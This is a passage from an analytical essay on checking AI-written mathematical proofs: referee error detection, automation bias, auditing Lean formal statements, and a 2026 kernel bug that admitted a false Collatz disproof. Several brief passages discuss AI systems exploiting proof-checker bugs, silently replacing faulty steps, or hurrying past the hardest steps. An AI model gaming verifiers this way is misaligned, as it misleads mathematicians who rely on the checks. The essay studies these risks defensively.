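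The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof tried to check everything. After years of work, Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the paper anyway. Hales and his collaborators later published a list of errors in it, and a formal proof confirmed the theorem. The referees were right about the theorem, but the 99% was how confident they felt, not a success rate over similar cases. Nobody could have calculated such a rate, because no panel had refereed many proofs like it.

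None of these studies gives a detection rate. Measuring one would mean planting known errors in proofs and counting how many the referees found. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) did this in medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, they sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, who found about three of the nine on average. This figure does not apply directly to mathematics, because proofs are very different from clinical trials and a mathematical referee may spend weeks on one paper. But it shows that an assumed rate of 80% could be badly wrong. If referees detected only 33% of errors, the break-even error rate in the earlier example of a 40-hour check would be 6% instead of 2.5%.

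A detection rate measured on human papers might not hold for AI papers. Tao argues that human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that readers use these signs to decide where to slow down. An AI system can write easy and difficult steps equally smoothly. The First Proof referees often saw a worse pattern, in which AI answers set out routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried past the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments".

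### Attention when errors are rare

People may check less carefully as AI proofs improve, though the evidence for this comes from outside mathematics. In the visual search experiments described earlier, people missed more targets when targets were rare. In a study of trust in machines, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%.

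Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, review earlier research of this kind, much of it on simulated flying and process control. They conclude that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that practice and instructions do not remove it. It is most severe when several tasks compete for people's attention.

A mathematician who refereed a proof after hearing that three AI systems had approved it would be in a similar position to the radiologists. The effect may be smaller, because a radiologist gives a quick verdict on an image, whereas a referee has to follow an argument and often explain it in a report, which makes it harder to agree without thinking. But a referee who skips a step because it looks routine is relying on the kind of trust that these experiments studied. An experiment that gave mathematicians flawed proofs, with and without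 an AI's approval, could settle the matter.

### How many clean checks it takes

The evidence that AI systems are reliable on informal proofs has come mainly from people checking the proofs, and it takes more checks to establish a lower error rate. If a system's error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen proofs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. So after n checks without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 300 checks without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

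Current tests are much smaller than this. A system that solved all ten problems in a test could still have an error rate of up to 26%. (The approximation 3/n gives 30%, but it is rough for small n.) ProofCouncil solved nine out of ten in October, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39% on problems of that kind. Each First Proof batch gives ten answers per system and occupies about 30 experts for two days, so collecting 3,000 answers from one system would take 300 batches.

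A system can also fail this test even if its true error rate is low enough. If that rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 proofs is only 22%. If the checkers found one error, they would need to check about 4,700 proofs in total, and find no others, to show that the rate was below 0.1%. The system might be obsolete by the time they finished. ProofCouncil, for example, ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro in June and was running on GPT-6 Astra four months later.

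The result would apply only to proofs like those in the sample. First Proof uses problems with human solutions of at most eight or twelve pages, while one of OpenAI's manuscripts, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has 199. If 5% of a system's eight-page proofs were wrong, and errors were equally likely on every page, about 72% of its 200-page proofs would be wrong. Real errors are not spread so evenly, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Finding it would require checking long proofs, which take people the longest to read. There are also too few famous open problems to sample thousands of them.

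### Measuring with machines instead

OpenAI supplied a formal proof for the 199-page result, so nobody has to extrapolate from shorter papers to decide whether to believe it. Formal proofs could also help measure how reliable informal ones are. Researchers could take a random sample of 3,000 AI-written papers and have another AI system try to formalize them all. If it succeeded with 2,940, experts would have to read only the other 60. At 40 hours each, that would take 2,400 hours instead of 120,000. If the experts found no errors in the 60, the evidence would be about as strong as 3,000 clean human checks, provided the formal statements matched the theorems in the papers.

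This would measure how often the theorems are true, which can differ from how often the written proofs are right. A system that formalizes a paper can fill a gap or replace a faulty step, just as Axiom Math's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups had to deal with errors in published human proofs. The researchers would need a record of these repairs to say how often the original proofs failed.

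The sample would also have to be random, but the OpenAI papers with Lean code are not a random sample of the release. According to Xena, OpenAI seems to have published before some of the formalizations were complete. The papers without code may be longer, belong to subjects that Mathlib covers poorly, or contain errors that blocked the formalization. A clean record for the formalized papers is therefore weak evidence about the papers without code, which account for all three withdrawals.

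AI checkers that read informal proofs are easier to apply to every paper, but someone has to measure their reliability too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26 (about 90%) and overturned three, where the judge had objected to a missing case that the proposition did not require. This is a good result, but the proofs were of classical propositions, not new research.

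It is harder to measure what a checker misses, because somebody has to find errors in proofs it has approved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives two examples. Twelve rounds of checking by models from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. In another manuscript, three AI reviews passed a repaired proof that still contained a fatal error. These examples are not a random sample, but if the twelve rounds were independent and each had even a 25% chance of catching an error like the one in the Manin draft, all twelve would miss it only about 3% of the time. Either that error was unusually hard to see, or the rounds tended to miss the same kinds of error.

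Software faults can also distort the figures. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three AI models reviewed each proof. In one case, two of them found real flaws and the third crashed. The program recorded the crash as a rejection, so the stored result looked like a unanimous rejection. That proof was wrong anyway, but if the same thing often happened with sound proofs, an error rate calculated from the stored verdicts would be too high.

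To calibrate an AI checker, researchers need proofs they already know to be correct or flawed. The set built from the June First Proof reports has 13 flawed proofs and only three correct ones. A checker that accepted all three correct proofs could still reject up to 63% of correct proofs in general. Researchers could easily enlarge the set by planting errors in proofs that a kernel has already verified, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make. Experts still have to read AI-written proofs to label those errors.

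## What a machine-checked proof leaves for people to check

A proof assistant's kernel rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. A formal proof that the kernel accepts is therefore as good from an unreliable AI system as from a reliable one, and nobody has to sample thousands of a system's proofs to learn how often it makes mistakes. This is the best case for replacing human checkers with machines, because people can believe a theorem without reading its proof once the kernel has accepted it.

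The claim is hard to dispute for the steps of a proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized it in 24 days, and the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

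But somebody still has to find out exactly what the kernel accepted, and whether the kernel was working properly. Xena lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly if AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal theorem?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

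### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

To illustrate the first question, Xena gives a formal statement that takes up one line of Lean. In ordinary notation it reads:

for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But it is false, because ℕ, the set of natural numbers, includes 0 in Lean. That allows many counterexamples, such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Requiring a and b to be positive repairs the statement, and c then needs no condition, because aⁿ + bⁿ cannot be 0.

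This mistake would probably do little harm. A false statement has no valid proof, so an AI system would fail to prove it, and somebody would look for the reason. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because a valid proof exists and the kernel will accept it, as with the version of the √2 theorem that covers only odd numbers.

Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. In a discussion among Lean users about AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) warned that inconsistent variables placed before a theorem can make a worthless proof look believable. An auditor therefore has to read more than the theorem's own line. Rute added that such tricks had been rare.

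### How much an auditor has to read

Anyone who knows Lean can audit the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few minutes, even though Anthropic's proof is 13 million lines long, because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. An audit takes longer when the theorem is about things that Mathlib does not yet define.

Xena describes an extreme case, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture in geometry that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The definitions for the classification of finite simple groups come to about 5,600 lines. They are part of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 of the library's files. The definitions include the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to none of the infinite families. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked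 those definitions carefully.

Even so, an auditor can skip most of the code. *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of personal notes, cites an estimate from the paper *Lean Atlas* that 95–99% of a formal proof needs no human review if one trusts Lean's checker and Mathlib. The classification fits this estimate, since the 5,600 lines to review are about 2% of the imported code. At an assumed 50 lines an hour, reading them would take 112 hours, nearly three times as long as the 40-hour check in the earlier examples. With the same detection rate and loss per error as in those examples, the audit breaks even when the chance of a mistake is 7%. For a theorem as widely used as the classification, a mistake might waste 200,000 hours, which would lower the break-even chance to 0.07%.

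According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the true sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof would exist. However, this only rules out a list that is too short. If a faulty definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and if it let in every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. An auditor could therefore concentrate on whether any definition is too broad. The code for the Hodge conjecture states the conjecture without proving it, so its definitions lack this evidence.

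Auditing a definition also benefits every later theorem that uses it, which is the argument for a reviewed library such as Mathlib. Avigad and colleagues, several of whom helped build Mathlib, are optimistic about AI in mathematics but "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think a hasty effort would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage. Unreviewed code is already accumulating. De Moura reports that Tau Ceti had over three million lines by October 2026, more than Mathlib.

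### Who checks the definitions?

DeMillo and Lipton argue that formalization only moves the difficulty from the proof to the definitions. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But V − E + F is 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped cavity, which has twice as many of each, and 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Euler assumed that solids had no holes or cavities, but in 1750 he lacked the concepts to say so. Mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on a definition that excluded the exceptions. DeMillo and Lipton fear that an AI system will subtly misread a conjecture while writing its definitions, and then produce a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

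A kernel cannot choose definitions, as the objection says, but a proof assistant would have helped in Euler's case. Somebody would have had to write down what counts as a solid, and if the definition had allowed picture frames, every attempted proof would have failed. Those failures would have shown that the definition was too broad. Mathematicians would still have had to decide which narrower definition to adopt, or whether to look instead for a more general formula that covers picture frames.

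DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that for truly interesting theorems, people will never finish refining the definitions and provers will always report failure. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis refute this prediction. But both theorems use concepts that mathematicians settled long ago, and the worry is more serious for a research paper that introduces its own concepts.

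### What OpenAI's Lean code states

Xena counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who heard only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

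DeMillo and Lipton, however, report that OpenAI described 162 of the papers as verified by Lean. Subtracting the 38 results from Xena's 290 still leaves 252, which is 90 more than 162. The two figures probably count different things. Xena's 290 covers results with any Lean code, including unfinished formalizations, whereas the 162 are papers that OpenAI called verified. OpenAI may also have added code after it made its count. Neither figure is the number of papers that have passed a statement audit. Xena's author stresses that for many of the papers nobody had yet answered all four questions, but had no reason to expect failures.

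The extent of formal verification varies by subject. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Lean had fully verified all but 22 of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science. The team's AI system then completed the formal proofs for three of the 22.

Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may not verify the paper's argument, because an AI system can replace faulty steps as it formalizes them. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between translating a proof so that Lean accepts it and translating it faithfully. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to use a step from the paper cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

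Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This result does not limit how often an AI system can translate ordinary papers correctly, and human translators cannot guarantee a faithful translation either.

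### Running the check

Xena's second question is whether the code compiles, and checking this for a large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine quickly ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine. De Moura mentions a larger project, of more than 50 million lines, and says that external checkers, as currently run, do not scale to that size. For the largest proofs, most mathematicians will have to rely on someone else's report that the check succeeded, although anyone with the hardware can repeat it.

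Code can also stop compiling when Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website with AI-written content applied Xena's four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, though repairing them left the theorems unchanged. A paper that relies on a Lean proof should therefore record which version of Lean checked it.

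The third question arises because a file can compile without proving the theorem. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and gives only a warning. An author can also add axioms, including the theorem itself. Rute would accept an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, along with code written to mislead. For such proofs it recommends a program called comparator, which compares the theorem in the code with a separate, trusted copy of the statement. A person has to check that the trusted copy is right, and software can do the rest.

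### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question, about bugs in the kernel, became urgent in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI's help, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a slightly old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

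The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, so it could accept a contradiction and therefore any theorem. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) lists the corrected version under the same date.

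The bug was found within three days, but a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention. A false proof of a plausible lemma in an obscure field might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The bug also got past comparator, which relied on the faulty kernel.

Nanoda's failure is more worrying than the kernel's, because independent checkers are supposed to catch such errors. De Moura found that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program, whereas DeMillo and Lipton attributed Nanoda's failure to blind spots that the programs shared. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported.

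Independent checkers therefore protect better against accidental errors than against deliberate attempts to exploit their bugs. An ordinary mistake is very unlikely to trigger a bug in both programs, but a person or an AI system could search for an invalid proof that both accept. Adding more checkers still helps, because the search can succeed only if all of them have usable bugs at the same time.

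The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was sceptical of this defence in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from theorems that anybody believed, but they show that a second checker provides some protection.

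Paulson prefers smaller kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, including the kind that caused the trouble in July. Proof assistants such as HOL Light construct these definitions from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson recommends HOL Light or its close relative HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

*Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. But nobody was hunting for bugs with powerful AI then, so some may have gone unnoticed. Breitner attributes the discoveries of 2026 to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen a system do this unless somebody had told it to.

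### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton see the July bug as an example of a more general problem. Someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They cite a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that inspecting a program is not enough, because the tools used to inspect and compile it could be compromised too. Each check depends on something else that needs checking, without end. They also warn that one undetected false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything and could undermine everything built on it.

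To accept that the steps of a machine-checked proof are valid, a reader does not have to trust the language model that found the argument or the process that turned it into Lean code. Mistakes there can affect what the formal statement means, but they cannot make an invalid step valid.

The Lean developers have tried to shorten the rest of the list. Con-leche, one of the additional kernels that now come with Lean, has a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent with set theory. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, with Breitner supervising closely. De Moura says that the proof eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel, and that con-leche can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The compiler could still introduce a fault, but a different compiler is unlikely to introduce the same one. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming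 language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But the proof would have had to trigger that bug, and con-leche would also have needed a fault that let it accept a false theorem. Any further checker would need checking too, though with each one, a less likely coincidence would be needed for an error to go unnoticed.

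Even a perfect kernel could accept proofs of false statements if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Hales addresses this concern in his case for Lean. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the informal theory of sets by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Mathematicians developed two solutions. Axiomatic set theory restricts which sets exist, while type theory, on which Lean is based, makes it a grammatical error to describe Russell's set. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms.

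Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with an added axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean and this extended set theory also have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The result covers Fermat's Last Theorem and the Collatz conjecture. So a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory takes no extra logical risk by using Lean for such theorems.

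The regress objection also applies to human checking. A referee can make mistakes, so can a second referee who checks the first, and both rely on published theorems they have not checked. DeMillo and Lipton are right that Lean does not provide absolute certainty. But the choice between a kernel and a referee depends on which makes fewer mistakes when checking the steps of a proof, and even the July bug is no reason to prefer the referee. A proof had to exploit that bug to get past the kernel, whereas ordinary mistakes regularly get past referees.

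### Which audits AI can take over

Most of the work on the last three questions is already automatic. A single command in Lean now runs a proof through the official kernel and the four additional ones. AI systems search the kernels for bugs and help write better kernels. People still decide which checkers to trust and which axioms to allow, but they do not have to decide again for every proof.

Statement audits are harder to automate. Chen and colleagues tested how well their system could write formal statements for 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all the statements compiled, but only 57–62% were faithful to the original, and nearly all the errors were ones Lean could not detect. The system did much better than general-purpose coding tools running on the same models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Stronger models are available, so the best systems may make fewer mistakes.

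AI systems can also look for such mistakes. When Artificial Wasteland audited its 26 files, six kernels accepted every file, but AI agents that compared the Lean statements with the website's text found 13 places where the text claimed more than the code proved. Artificial Wasteland lists 20 further discrepancies, mostly where a file proves something about its own definition but the text discusses the real thing. Nobody has measured how many discrepancies the agents missed.

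Some methods turn part of the audit into proofs that a kernel can check. If two AI systems formalize the same theorem separately, Lean can test whether each version follows from the other. If the test fails, the search for a proof may only have been too short. If it succeeds, the two versions are equivalent, so any mistake must be in both. Chen and colleagues describe a related method that uses several auxiliary statements to specify what the theorem should mean. The formal statement has to imply each of them, and together they have to imply the formal statement.

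An auditor can test a definition by proving familiar facts about the object it defines. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and no other simple group has that number. If Lean verifies a proof that the group in the code is simple and has 7,920 elements, the auditor does not have to read the code that constructs it. With tests like this, auditors could check a page of facts that any specialist would recognise instead of reading thousands of lines of definitions.

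Somebody still has to choose the tests and know what the answers should be. If two AI systems misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, their formal statements will agree and both be wrong. The mathematician who posed the problem knows what it was meant to say. The mathematicians who graded Google DeepMind's answers to Erdős's problems needed this kind of knowledge to recognise trivial readings of the questions.

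An hour-long audit of the formal statement is worth an expert's time if the error rate is above about 0.06%, the same threshold as for the hour-long check of the Jacobian counterexample. The code for 13% of OpenAI's results did not state the main theorem, so the rate at which AI systems fail to match code to papers would have to fall roughly 200-fold before the audit stopped being worthwhile. For theorems whose concepts are already in Mathlib, the audit may take only a few minutes, which makes the threshold even lower.

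## Knowing a theorem without following its proof

If an audit has confirmed a formal statement and a kernel has accepted its proof, a mathematician who uses the theorem without reading the proof is very unlikely to be relying on something false. Some philosophers and mathematicians think this person still lacks something that can only be gained by following the proof. If they are right, people have a reason to check proofs that does not weaken as errors become rarer.

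Philosophers call it testimony when someone believes a claim because another person has said so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, trusting a speaker in this way means treating them as an authority. The hearer gains knowledge by testimony when the speaker knows the claim and the hearer has no reason for doubt. Most people know their date of birth this way, and nearly everyone who knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true knows it this way.

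### The four-colour theorem

The philosophical debate about machine proofs began with the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof in the nineteenth century, and no one found the error for eleven years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a list of well over a thousand small configurations and had a computer check them all. They later wrote that this unprecedented use of computers dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to it.

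In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, and that probably none ever would. He thought a proof had to be surveyable. *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg) defines a surveyable proof as one that a rational agent can understand, review and verify as a whole. Nobody could survey the computer's calculations, so anyone who believed the theorem also had to believe that the computer had worked correctly. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment, so people could know it, but not a priori (by reasoning alone).

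Requiring proofs to be surveyable also excludes a lot of human mathematics. Dozens of people proved the classification of finite simple groups in hundreds of papers and books, and no one person has been able to follow the whole proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that many traditional proofs also depend on a fact about the world, namely that people did the calculations correctly.

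The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998, and Duede and Davey defend it in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Someone working through a long proof has to remember that an earlier lemma was proved. They rely on the reasoning they remember, rather than inferring the lemma from the reliability of their memory, and they are entitled to do so unless they have some reason to distrust their memory. On Burge's view, Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done by hand, only faster.

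Burge took a similar view of testimony. As Malmgren (2006) explains it, when a speaker has a priori grounds for a claim, a hearer who accepts the speaker's word has them too, if all goes well. Malmgren disputes this view.

Duede and Davey argue that Burge's defence does not cover language models. Appel and Haken could in principle say which configuration their program was checking and how, but nobody can say this about a model's internal calculations. A model's verdict alone therefore provides only the same kind of evidence as a good track record. With a proof checker, however, a person could say at any moment which inference it is checking and under which rule. Duede and Davey conclude that people can gain a priori knowledge from a proof that an opaque model wrote and nobody can read, provided that a transparent program has checked it.

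This dispute is about what kind of knowledge a computer can provide. It has less bearing on whether to check a proof, because Tymoczko agreed that people had good grounds for believing the four-colour theorem.

### From a textbook to an oracle

The value of checking a proof personally depends on what the person would otherwise be trusting. Someone who uses a theorem from a standard textbook without reading its proof can rely on the many readers who have been through it, and a false theorem would probably have led to contradictions elsewhere. If the chance of an error is one in a million, a reader who catches 80% of errors and finds none lowers it to one in five million. That much extra protection against error hardly justifies an afternoon's work. The reader would mainly gain independence from other people's word, and perhaps some understanding.

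A colleague's word is usually weaker evidence. If a colleague's claims are wrong one time in 20, the same check lowers the chance of error from 5% to about 1%. But people do rely on colleagues. Richard Lipton, who now criticises OpenAI's mass release of proofs, wrote in *the four color theorem* (2009) that he tended to believe Appel and Haken's proof, though "not on any first hand knowledge". He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming and told him some of the details.

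Some colleagues' confidence is also worth more than others'. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) repeats a friend's description of the logician Boris Zilber as "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because his conjectures turned out to be false but led people to the right ideas. Specialists can ask each other for the argument and judge it, but an outsider can only adopt an expert's confidence.

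Some proofs are too long for a person to check. For example, a computer search showed in 2016 that if every positive whole number is coloured red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² must all have the same colour. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, report that the record of the search takes up about 200 terabytes and that replaying it takes a computing cluster about two days. They also estimate that a person could read about 1,000 elementary steps of a formal proof per hour. At that speed, a proof with 500 million steps would take 250 years of full-time work.

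Reading part of it would not help much. A person who spent 1,000 hours on a random selection of the steps would have a 0.2% chance of finding a single faulty one. Inspecting the checking program and how it represents the problem, or running a second program, would be far more useful.

Yu and Jia describe a traditionalist view on which a 200-terabyte proof explains no more than an oracle would. That may be true, but anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof. A machine that answered only "true" or "false" would give its users nothing to check, even if it had never been wrong. To test an answer, they would have to find their own proof or disproof, and then they would no longer need the machine.

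The oracle's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems. 10,000 correct answers would give 95% confidence that its error rate on similar questions was below about 0.03%. But people can only check its answers to questions they have settled some other way, and they would most want to use it on questions they cannot settle. A machine that was right only when a reasonably short proof existed could have the same record as one that was always right.

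If the oracle is reliable on the question, someone who believes its answer can reasonably be said to know the theorem. High probability does not always seem to be enough for knowledge. A person with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery can be almost certain of losing, but many philosophers would deny that the person knows it before the draw. Easwaran points out that this confidence has no connection with which ticket wins. A reliable oracle's answer does depend on the truth, since it would very probably have been different if the theorem had been false. However, the user cannot convince anyone who doubts the oracle.

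### Evidence that is more reliable than a proof

Mathematicians already have a tool somewhat like the oracle, but they don't count its answers as proofs. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number n is prime. It picks smaller numbers at random and looks for a "witness", a number with a property that shows n is not prime. If n is not prime, at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, so k independent picks all miss with probability at most 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for 20 picks.

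In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) compares this with the schoolbook method of dividing n by every number up to its square root. That method is a proof, but it takes many more calculations, each of which could go wrong. Suppose n is about a trillion and a computer makes one mistake in every 10 billion operations. The schoolbook method needs up to a million divisions, so the chance of a mistake is about one in 10,000. Twenty rounds of Miller–Rabin take roughly 3,000 operations, so the chance is about one in 3 million. The added risk of missing every witness is negligible.

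The probabilistic test is thus about 300 times safer in this example, but mathematicians still won't use it to add a number to the list of largest known primes. They do use it to choose primes for encryption. Fallis quotes the computer scientist David Harel's joke that probabilistic methods are fine for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival". Fallis compares mathematicians to medieval courts, which used circumstantial evidence to choose suspects but required a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a capital crime. He concludes that no known goal of mathematicians, such as avoiding error, explains why they reject probabilistic proofs.

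Easwaran suggests that ordinary proofs are transferable and the Miller–Rabin primality test is not. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each of its steps, without having to trust the author. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number n is prime by using randomly chosen smaller numbers. Even when n is not prime, up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may fail to reveal this, so a dishonest author could publish a list of 100 numbers that all seem to support the false claim that n is prime. The reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random.

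A reader could run the test again with new random numbers, but Easwaran says this produces new evidence rather than transferring the author's proof. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that these arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. Fallis replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the community's goals matter, but that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Jackson's and Fallis's objections have some force, because a test that anyone can repeat in a second does not require much trust. The case for requiring transferability is stronger against the oracle, since asking it the same question again would only produce another unexplained answer.

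### Can a language model justify a theorem?

In the same 2025 paper that defines surveyability, Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs written by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They start from the contrast that interested Fallis. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups but reject primality tests that may be more reliable than either proof. They conclude that mathematical justification must require something other than reliability.

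Their next premise is that a model's past success does not show which concepts it has learned. They borrow an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a function called "quus" that gives the same results as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number. A model that had learned quus would pass every addition test people had given it. It might even have learned a version of addition on which 2 + 2 is 5 on line 1,389 of a proof. Its record could make people almost certain of its answers, but only in the way a primality test does.

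One objection is that people also learn addition from a limited number of examples. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way. Models are more like an alien intelligence, and they already behave strangely. For example, early models could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed to prove the same of √3.

This reply makes the argument depend on how models behave, although its conclusion is supposed to hold however reliable they are. If long experience showed that models erred less often than mathematicians, their strange behaviour would no longer count against them. The difference in biology and culture would remain, but it is mainly a reason to expect unfamiliar errors.

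The quus argument also applies mainly to taking a model's word for a result. If a written proof contains the line 2 + 2 = 5, a reader can see that the line is wrong, whoever wrote it. Tanswell and Berg accept that a proof people can check gives the same justification wherever it came from. Their case therefore also depends on the premise that human checking of complex proofs is "largely a mirage".

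To support this, they use the writer Cory Doctorow's idea of a "reverse centaur", a person who serves as backup for a machine instead of being helped by it. People are bad at watching for rare mistakes. A model's mistakes can also turn up in routine passages where no competent mathematician would go wrong, and fluent prose makes them harder to notice. The First Proof referees' reports and the experiments on radiologists support parts of this argument.

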